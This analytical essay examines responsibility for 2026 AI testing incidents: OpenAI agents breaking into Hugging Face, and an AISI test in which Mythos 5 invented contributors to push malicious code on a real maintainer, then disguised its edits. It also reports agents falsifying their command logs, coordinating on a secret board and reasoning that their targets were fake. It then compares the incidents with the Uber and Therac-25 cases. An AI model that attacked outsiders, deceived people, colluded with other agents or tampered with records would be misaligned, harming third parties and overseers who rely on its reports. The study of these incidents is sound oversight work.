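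The agents did not all behave alike. One reportedly recognised that another agent had uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face and kept away from the activity. Another is said to have vetoed a plan to deceive people, although it had taken part in the break-in. These cases weaken any claim that the set-up left the models no alternative. They do not help OpenAI either, because the restraint of a few agents did not protect Hugging Face from the others.

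### Hugging Face's own weaknesses

According to OpenAI, the agents got into Hugging Face through flaws in how its servers processed uploaded datasets, then used secrets taken from one machine to get into others. They went from running code on a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Better separation within the system would probably have slowed them down. Under the NESS test, these weaknesses and the credentials that users had left publicly exposed are all causes of the outcome.

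Hugging Face's security weaknesses do not excuse OpenAI. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in a hacking test, and the weaknesses would have done no harm that week without the agents. They may matter to Hugging Face's own users, because it owes them reasonable security. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, replaced credentials and told the public before OpenAI knew that its models were involved.

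### AISI's test and the invented contributors

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, a model in one of AISI's tests began acting against real people. On July 28, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

AISI then found that agents had taken 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI found none in the remaining 44 runs, which used five other models.

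In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several contributors and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent real people files and messages, some of which contained harmful code. An agent left public offers to cooperate with other agents, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

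The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI says it has found no resulting real-world harm, but admits that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The finding of no harm is a little generous, because people with no part in the test had to deal with fake colleagues and may be less welcoming to the next stranger who offers them help. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had approached.

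### What AISI says of its own choices

AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and concedes that it was too slow to reconsider the risk. It also correctly points out that no agent escaped from the sandbox, but this does little to defend AISI, because an escape would at least have meant that someone had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

AISI calls testing with safeguards off common practice. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* qualifies the assurance that the tested configurations are not on sale. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, and that version also lacks the classifiers built into the related model that is generally available. The tested configuration was closer to what those organisations get than to ordinary use.

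In several runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI had accidentally created the same condition as the impossible tasks in ExploitGym. It accepts that near-impossible tasks probably make models more likely to overstep, but says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent did the same thing even though it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

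AISI did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. It says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed these instructions. AISI was therefore relying on the developers' training as a safeguard, even though it was running the test because nobody could be sure what the models would do.

The runs themselves had no live monitoring. General security monitoring detected the unusual traffic three days after the first unsanctioned actions. AISI says purpose-built monitoring could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

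AISI writes that the extent and severity of the behaviour went beyond what it had anticipated. But on July 21, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, AISI published a post reporting that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. By then, OpenAI's disclosure had led Anthropic to stop its own cybersecurity tests. AISI had less reason than Anthropic to think OpenAI's incident applied to its own tests, since OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment and AISI's environment was open by design. However, an open environment was, if anything, a stronger reason to pause than a closed one.

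In August, AISI promised to justify internet access case by case, to build monitoring that can block actions during a run, and to check that tasks can be solved by the intended route. By then it had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, iTnews reports. On October 1 it published an update on its changes and the remaining work. Anthropic confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

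### Replaying the attack

AISI's first report did not settle how far the model had understood that its targets were real. AISI and Anthropic shared transcripts and findings, then published separate studies of the question on October 23. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's experiments in full.

Long tasks overflow a model's working memory, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary, and the model continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another program simulated responses from the internet, and separately asked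 it what it thought of the attack.

With about four additions, Mythos 5's output more often than not described the attack as out of scope and harmful to a real person, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16 additions, it carried on in every run, which by the researchers' definition included preparing a harmful action. It usually stopped only when they added a section headed with an instruction not to attack, and even then it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

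This result counts against both the developer and the evaluator. If telling the model the truth made no difference, ignorance cannot have been the main reason for the attack, and the model's tendency to carry on regardless came from its training. But a plain prohibition stopped the model in 22 of 25 cases, and AISI had not given one. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers put the ban in a mid-task summary with 16 other corrections. AISI could have tried a one-sentence ban at the start of the original test, though it might have worked better or worse there.

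When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons to think not. They identified 15 kinds of reason that they considered clearly invalid, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file for AI coding assistants in the maintainer's project, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial world. Some of its arguments were circular, such as that no proper exercise would direct an attack at a stranger, so the person under attack could not be a stranger. This bears on responsibility because the model was treating its assumption that the evaluator had acted properly as permission to attack.

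Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task. They acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect, because they do not know how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic, which does know, had already said after its own study of the Irregular cases that dropping certain exercises probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

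Six of the seven models compared in the replays frequently continued the attack in circumstances where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's later Opus 5.5. The gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw the gap clearly in three models, all of them Anthropic's.

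AISI also built 100 fictional hacking exercises, each of which gave the model a chance to attack an outsider through shared software. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. No other model exceeded 8%, and three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 stayed at 1% or below. When Mythos 5 did not try, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, while the newer Anthropic models mostly cited scope or harm.

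Järviniemi and colleagues are not confident that Anthropic has since fixed the problem. Suspicion of an alignment test appeared much more often in the newer models' runs than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2%, and it may explain why the newer models behaved well. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs the output correctly identified the responses it was getting as fabricated.

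These comparisons support the limited claim that the model contributes to an attack. In the same kind of situation, some models attack often and others rarely or never, so an evaluator's choices do not produce an attack by themselves. The original test also supports this claim. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, while the five less troublesome models took none in 44 runs combined, although some of them may simply have been less capable. This does not mean that AISI's share in the cause was small, because a closed connection would have protected the maintainer from every one of these models.

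Anthropic broadly agrees with AISI that the model was at fault, although that finding reflects badly on Anthropic. The finding suits AISI, so its study might be discounted without Anthropic's agreement. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) quotes an early August statement in which Anthropic said that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. That statement emphasised testing, but by October Anthropic was calling its model's behaviour severe, according to Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026).

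### Who controlled what, and which excuses remain

| | OpenAI's test | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Training of the model | OpenAI | Anthropic for Mythos 5, OpenAI for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Switching off the filters | OpenAI | AISI, using access it had as a trusted partner |
| Environment | OpenAI, with JFrog's software inside it | AISI |
| Internet connection | Closed, with a way round through Artifactory | Open by AISI's choice |
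| Task | ExploitGym's authors wrote it; OpenAI chose to run it | AISI |
| Monitoring | OpenAI | AISI |

OpenAI has almost nobody to share the blame with. JFrog sold software with serious flaws, but it had no real chance to prevent the escape, because it learned of the first flaw on July 6 and the agents got out through another two days later. JFrog also didn't decide to make a package server part of the barrier between a hacking model and the internet. OpenAI can still argue that the models' abilities surprised it, but that argument, which would have been fairly good in April, was poor by July 7.

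AISI cannot blame anyone else for the open connection or the lack of monitoring, because it used no vendor and made those decisions itself. It can say that it never told the model to deceive anyone, which has some weight against a charge of recklessness. It can also say that it did not train the model, but that has less weight, because the developers gave AISI unfiltered models so that it could discover unwelcome things about them. Finding one does not excuse letting it reach the public. AISI's strongest points in mitigation are that it contained the incident within an hour, notified those affected before publishing, and named its own errors.

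Anthropic, by contrast, did not choose the open connection, write the faulty prompts or run the monitoring. In its August progress report, it correctly noted that the model "had been deliberately given internet access", which was AISI's decision. But Anthropic is still responsible for how it trained Mythos 5, and the replays rule out the excuse that a reasonable model would have made the same mistake.

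By July 24, Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had attacked outsiders during one of Irregular's tests, but it did not tell the public until July 30. AISI's runs with the same model went wrong from July 25 to 28. If Anthropic did not warn the other evaluators who were running Mythos 5 without filters, it withheld the information they most needed during those few days. Even with a warning, AISI might have carried on, as it did after OpenAI's disclosure, but it would then have had to explain why it left the connection open for a model that it knew had already attacked outsiders.

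## Outside investigations of AI tests and of a fatal test drive

Most of what the public knows about the testing incidents of 2026 comes from the organisations that took part in them. Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular. Irregular was running its own investigation at the time, and its spokesperson praised Anthropic's transparency and looked forward to working with it again, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). AISI exchanged findings about its own test with Anthropic, whose model was involved. Some of these organisations' accounts contain damaging admissions, but each organisation decided what its own report would cover.

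In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which has to explain itself, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, with possible consequences for the actor. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a professional body. Bovens does not count openness alone as accountability, since an organisation can publish a great deal without having to answer questions. By his definition, the labs' reports provide transparency, but they become part of accountability only when someone can ask about what they leave out.

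### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

OpenAI let the three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research visit three times between July 29 and August 16, for a total of six days. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. Their 91-page analysis came out on August 26, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI relied on advisers it had engaged itself to check them, including the security company CrowdStrike, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

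The agreement allowed METR to ask seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question, the only one about a cause that people outside OpenAI had helped to create.

The agreement excluded from METR's investigation how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and how well OpenAI had investigated it. The day before it agreed to these terms, METR had published an outline of what a proper investigation should cover, including the models' training and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The case against OpenAI rests largely on its training of the research model, the advice in June that a run need not stop, and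 the decision to resume testing on July 7. METR's report records that OpenAI approved the restart, but METR had no mandate to ask why.

METR also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. This seriously limited METR's investigation, because METR could read what the model had written but could not replay its runs with altered evidence, which Anthropic and AISI did with Mythos 5.

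OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. It also allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR could say whether a redaction mattered, and it states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions.

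METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Its investigators could read only a small part of the around 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents had been copies of the same model. METR found that the model was often biased in favor of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and that one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had disguised malicious code as a routine test. METR says it cannot rule out that the model misled the investigators. Relying on one of the models under investigation to sort the evidence is more troubling than the $400,000.

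Critics objected that a report is not independent if its subject can edit it, however good the investigators are. They also pointed out that OpenAI could refuse to invite METR again, which gave METR a reason to be gentle. A footnote in METR's own report gives this complaint some support. In it, the investigators write that they were aware they might discourage companies from letting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They nonetheless stand by their conclusions.

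The best reply to the critics is that OpenAI gave the investigators more time and data when they asked. It had planned one two-day visit, which began with about 80 transcripts. METR wrote in its first draft that the data was too incomplete for confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited the team back. During the second visit, METR discovered that its transcripts, by then about 285, covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI checked, put the share at roughly 30%, and supplied enough transcripts to raise it above 90%. From these, METR learned that agents had found ways to falsify the record of their own commands. It counted at least 96 cases in which they succeeded, all apparently small-scale trials, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

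METR's right to publish the limits of its work seems to have mattered, because both invitations followed a draft that described what was missing. But OpenAI could have refused each time. On August 3, METR had proposed a wider set of data, and OpenAI initially chose to continue with what it had already shared because collecting the rest would take too long. The extensions gave METR more evidence but did not expand the set of questions it was investigating.

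Even on these terms, METR found that about 1,200 agents used the secret message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI had described them as looking for solutions to their tasks. The agents believed that a program would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. No such check existed, so they could have submitted answers they had already worked out by cheating and received full marks. This weakness in OpenAI's test had nothing to do with the benchmark's impossible tasks.

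### The inquiry at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR broader terms in an agreement it announced on September 9. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information. The agreement covers all four break-ins during Irregular's exercises, including the January case, which Anthropic had not yet examined closely. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to an extension, although Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

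If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. By early December, METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents or its planned review of AISI's incident. A thorough inquiry can take longer than eight weeks, so the delay proves little. For now, OpenAI is the only one of these organisations whose incident has led to a published outside investigation. Anthropic's and AISI's accounts are more self-critical than most, but readers still have to take them largely on trust.

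METR did publish a report on Anthropic in November, about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It shows how a company may redact findings even after giving evaluators generous access. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know how much is missing. The incident report could be redacted less, since a log of a break-in may not be as commercially sensitive as research speed. But evidence of who knew what, and when, may also be in documents that a company would prefer to keep private.

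### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. The incident reports support this, since an outsider testing the finished GPT-5.6 Sol would have learned nothing about who could stop a run or why agents shared a password.

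Both labs have now let evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic gave the six METR employees company equipment and workspace but kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

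Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with considerably different tasks on November 16: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out, among other things, whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal.
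- METR is to examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. It can test versions of the model saved along the way.
- Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. This makes it closer to a contractor than to a forum in Bovens's sense.

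The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces more of the terms. Under these terms, as reproduced there, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement would be awkward in an incident inquiry, because the most useful thing an employee could say might be that a manager had ignored a warning, and the manager's company would decide whether to confirm it.

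METR's November terms improve on the August agreement because they let it study training, which the earlier agreement excluded. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in an incident and analyse their training data. The November terms provide some of this access for one training run.

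Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

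A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's reports, which partly answers the worry about suppression. The point about authority still stands, because a lab can stop working with METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Of Bovens's three elements, METR can ask questions and pass judgement as far as its contract allows, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity.

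Evaluators also run dangerous tests. AISI was a trusted outside tester when its own test went wrong. During its investigation of OpenAI, METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol without cyber filters because the filters had interfered with its analysis. The reason was good, and nothing suggests that harm followed, but an investigator running an unfiltered model needs containment and monitoring as much as anyone else does. If an embedded evaluator's experiment ever harmed an outsider, the lab and the evaluator would both have a stake in the findings, so someone else would have to investigate.

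### The test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a car that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Herzberg was clearly an affected third party. Rafaela Vasquez, Uber's safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in November 2019. Uber's driving system had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. It had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, much as AI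 labs switch off filters for a test. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It could check recordings of its drivers but rarely did.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It said Uber contributed through inadequate procedures for assessing risk, ineffective oversight of its drivers, and a lack of adequate means to counter automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to a poor safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's Department of Transportation. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain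 of actions and decisions" by Uber.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the driver, but none of the people at Uber who had decided to use a single driver, delay the car's braking or leave recordings unwatched. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The company had settled with members of Herzberg's family within days of the crash. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

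Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had only limited control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had to fly with unreliable speed readings after the autopilot disengaged over the Atlantic in 2009.

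Vasquez fits the idea only in part. She had working brakes and one main task, which the NTSB found she had neglected, although her lawyers disputed that she had been watching a show on her phone. In Hart's terms, she had a clear role-responsibility. But Uber knew, or should have known, that a person who watches a mostly reliable machine for hours will start to look away. It had removed the colleague who might have noticed, and it seldom checked the recordings that would have shown the problem. She deserved some of the blame, but it was a mistake to treat her share as the only one that merited a prosecution.

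Nobody in the AI tests of 2026 was in quite this position, because nobody was watching the runs live with a duty to intervene. The nearest equivalents are OpenAI's on-call staff and the unnamed engineers who set up Irregular's environment. To their credit, none of the companies has publicly singled out an employee. A vendor can also take the blame, as Meta's brief statement about Irregular suggests. Elish's term fits a vendor less well, since a company can defend itself better than a safety driver can, but blaming a vendor similarly diverts attention from the larger organisation's choices.

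### What legal powers would add

The NTSB decides which questions to investigate, can subpoena documents and witnesses, and does not need a company's approval to publish. It still depends on companies for help. Under what it calls the party system, Uber's engineers supplied data and technical expertise to the Tempe investigation, just as OpenAI's researchers did for METR. But the NTSB can exclude a company that breaks its rules and continue without it, whereas METR would have to leave if it fell out with a lab. In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from another crash investigation for releasing information without approval, although Tesla said it had withdrawn.

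With such powers, an investigator at OpenAI could have asked the on-call staff what they knew on June 27 and whoever approved the restart on July 7 what others had told them. The investigator could also have demanded the training records and a working copy of the research model. METR saw only one transcript from before July 6 and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical to the incident was missing from the days after that. That assurance may well be correct, but a federal investigator would have had less need to take OpenAI's word, because witnesses who lie to federal investigators risk prosecution.

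An investigator with the power to compel evidence would probably help most in the Irregular cases. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it no power over Irregular, OpenAI, Meta or Google. An investigator who could compel all five companies might establish whether the open connection resulted from a misunderstanding or a misconfiguration by reading the contracts, the messages between engineers and the network's configuration records. The investigator could also compare the labs' transcripts with the logs of the company that several models seem to have attacked, and tell that company which model did what.

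The NTSB does not fully meet Bovens's definition of accountability either, because it can recommend changes but cannot punish anyone or order them to act. Bovens calls this kind of accountability diagonal, since bodies such as ombudsmen and audit offices investigate independently and leave the consequences to others. US law keeps the NTSB's reports out of civil suits for damages so that its investigators can concentrate on safety instead of fault. In Tempe, the consequences came from prosecutors and fell on far fewer parties than the NTSB's findings did. A similar board for AI could therefore explain a testing incident very well without ensuring that the right party answered for it.

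A subpoena would not have solved METR's hardest practical problem either, which was the amount of material. METR had more than 70,000 messages and files and over a thousand very long transcripts, some of which the agents had tampered with, whereas the NTSB had one car, one road and a few seconds of sensor data to reconstruct. A government investigator would face the same amount of material as METR and would also need AI to read it, preferably a model that had not taken part.

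The speed of an investigation also matters. The NTSB took 20 months to publish its final report on the Tempe crash, while METR published less than seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began. AI labs may release several generations of models in 20 months, and even a perfect report on the first would come too late to protect people from the later ones. METR was fast partly because it accepted narrow terms, but an agency could publish early factual findings and leave its conclusions for later, as the NTSB did with its preliminary report on Tempe in May 2018.

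In AISI's case, an American board could not compel testimony, because AISI is a British government institute. Britain would have to give another body the power to question AISI, and that body would need enough technical skill to do so without borrowing experts from AISI or the labs whose models AISI tests.

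## Conceptual arguments: can many contribute and no one be to blame?

Suppose an investigator obtained every message and configuration file from the Irregular cases. She might find that a dozen people had each made a small mistake, and that the break-ins were far out of proportion to any of them. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The term can mean only that the people to blame are hard to find, or it can mean that nobody is to blame. An organisation under criticism has an incentive to blur the difference.

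### Blaming the top, the group or the person

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He argued that officials are still personally responsible for their own contributions, provided that these helped cause the outcome and that the officials did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He rejected the two usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole.

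Blaming the person at the top often achieves little. Thompson (2014) observes in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for anyone else responsible often stops there. When Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests came to light, its chief executive resigned, accepting responsibility but denying any wrongdoing, according to Quartz's *When a company does something wrong*. Blaming only the organisation, on the other hand, treats every member as equally guilty or equally innocent. Thompson does not object to fining companies, as long as accountability doesn't stop there.

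Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, also responds to the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which is common in large organisations. If this excuses one person, it excuses everyone else who could say the same, and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome in the absence of any other sufficient action.

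He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions at the well. Similarly, there is no obvious culprit if the outcome is described as "AI models broke into several companies", but fairly few people could be responsible if it is described as "nobody tested whether the sandbox could reach the internet".

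Thompson's complaint about the US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 applies to some of the incident reports of 2026. The commission deliberately blamed no individual, and it sometimes used phrases such as "information was not shared". A reader who wanted to fix the system could not tell whose job to change. Irregular's statement that internet access "was unintentionally made available" has the same defect. Blameless postmortems are useful because people speak more freely when they do not fear punishment. But Thompson argues that reformers need to know who decided what, even if they punish nobody.

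### Four barriers and a radiation machine

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum extended Thompson's problem to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. One of her main examples was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. At least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, found many contributing causes. The manufacturer, AECL, had removed the hardware locks that protected patients on earlier models and relied on software, some of it carried over from those models. If an operator corrected the settings quickly, the machine could fire a powerful beam without the equipment that should have been in its path. Operators had got used to dismissing the machine's frequent, cryptic error messages. When hospitals reported injuries, AECL told them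 an overdose was impossible.

Nissenbaum named four barriers that keep anyone from answering for such harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, updates them for machine learning.

- **Many hands.** Several teams write a program, which depends on other programs and on hardware. For the Therac-25, the hands included a programmer, AECL's engineers and managers, hospital staff and regulators.
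- **Bugs.** People treat software errors as a natural hazard that nobody could have prevented.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** Once people have blamed the machine, they stop looking for the humans behind it.
- **Ownership without liability.** Software companies keep the rights to their products while using licence terms to disclaim responsibility for the damage. This fits the Therac-25 least well, since patients and families sued AECL and obtained settlements.

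Much like "bug" in 1996, the word "misconfiguration" makes errors in the AI tests sound unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues point out that better tools and stricter norms can turn a bug that was once unavoidable into negligence. The reverse can also happen, because a developer whose model has a known error rate can present each individual error as expected. Irregular's remark that break-ins occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations could be read in a similar way, but the low rate is a poor excuse because every break-in depended on a connection that someone could have closed.

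The Therac-25 accidents also show that people can be to blame for a harm even when many contributed to it. A coding error started the accidents, but the programmer was hardly the only person at fault, or even the most culpable. AECL had removed a physical protection, trusted a single layer of software in its place and dismissed reports that the software had failed.

### When the group is responsible and no member is

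In *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, van de Poel, Royakkers and Zwart (2015) say the problem arises when we can reasonably hold a collective morally responsible for an outcome but cannot reasonably hold any individual responsible for it (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). This definition is stricter than the sense used so far, because it excludes cases in which someone is to blame but is hard to identify.

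Their five conditions for blame resemble Porter and colleagues' but list capacity separately. The party must be capable of responsible action, have helped cause the outcome, have known or been able to know what might happen, have been free to act otherwise, and have done something wrong. Van de Poel told Quartz that each condition has stricter and looser versions. Knowledge can mean that someone knew of a danger or only that they could have known, with "all shades in between". Causation may or may not include failing to prevent something. If both are read strictly, it is much easier to conclude that nobody is to blame.

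The definition can apply because a group's members may together know enough to foresee a harm that none of them could foresee alone. Suppose that in the parcel-company case the vendor's engineer had remembered the open route but never seen the prompt, while the prompt's writer knew nothing of the route. Neither would have seen the danger, but anyone who knew about both would have. The review's criticism that the book doesn't adequately explain how far a collective reduces to its members has some merit. The definition requires a collective that can itself bear responsibility, and two companies joined by a contract may not be one.

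Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, who work on the formal theory of responsibility, were at first sceptical of such cases. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009) called it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility runs short in joint action. They later worked out when it does. *Voids or Fragmentation* defines a responsibility void as an outcome, or a feature of one, for which none of the individuals involved is responsible. On their account, people are responsible if they are minimally autonomous, their conduct was a cause under the NESS test, and they had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to make them a cause.

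Two friends, for example, agree to meet but forget to say where. Each picks one of two equally likely places, and they miss each other. Both contributed to the failure, but neither had an option with a better chance of success, so nobody is responsible for it.

The same reasoning applies to a simplified version of the open connection. A vendor and a lab can each check the connection before a run. Either check would find the opening and close it, so a break-in requires that neither party checks. If neither does and a break-in follows, each omission is a cause, because the other conditions would not have been enough without it. Suppose the lab believes there is a 5% chance that the vendor left the connection open. By skipping the check, the lab takes a risk of contributing to a break-in that it could have avoided by checking. It had a better option and is therefore responsible. The vendor is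 also responsible if it had similar doubts.

The result changes if each party is certain, for good reasons, that the other has checked. Each then believes that skipping its own check cannot contribute to a break-in, so checking seems no better than not checking. Neither is responsible, although a single check would have prevented the break-in. Braham and van Hees call this an epistemic void, which arises when everyone has a false but justified belief and therefore gives the real danger a probability of zero. A small but reasonable doubt on either side removes the void, unless checking would be so burdensome that nobody could reasonably ask for it.

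Braham and van Hees also prove a more general theorem, that the only arrangement that can never produce either a void or fragmentation is one with a dictator, someone who can force any outcome whatever the others do. Fragmentation is a second defect, in which the responsible people are responsible for different features of the outcome. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Ben, Alice and Charlie until the chair's casting vote appoints Ben. Ben and Alice are theorists and Charlie is not. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the hiring of a theorist, but not for the hiring of a man.

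No lab or vendor had that kind of control over the tests, so the theorem applies to arrangements like theirs. It proves only that a void or fragmentation will occur in some possible course of events, so it doesn't show whether either occurred in any particular test. It also counts every feature of an outcome, however trivial, and leaves out formal roles and offices, which matter a great deal when one company has hired another to build a sandbox. Braham and van Hees think fragmentation is usually the more acceptable defect, because a void lets culpable managers escape blame.

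### The five conditions and the open connection

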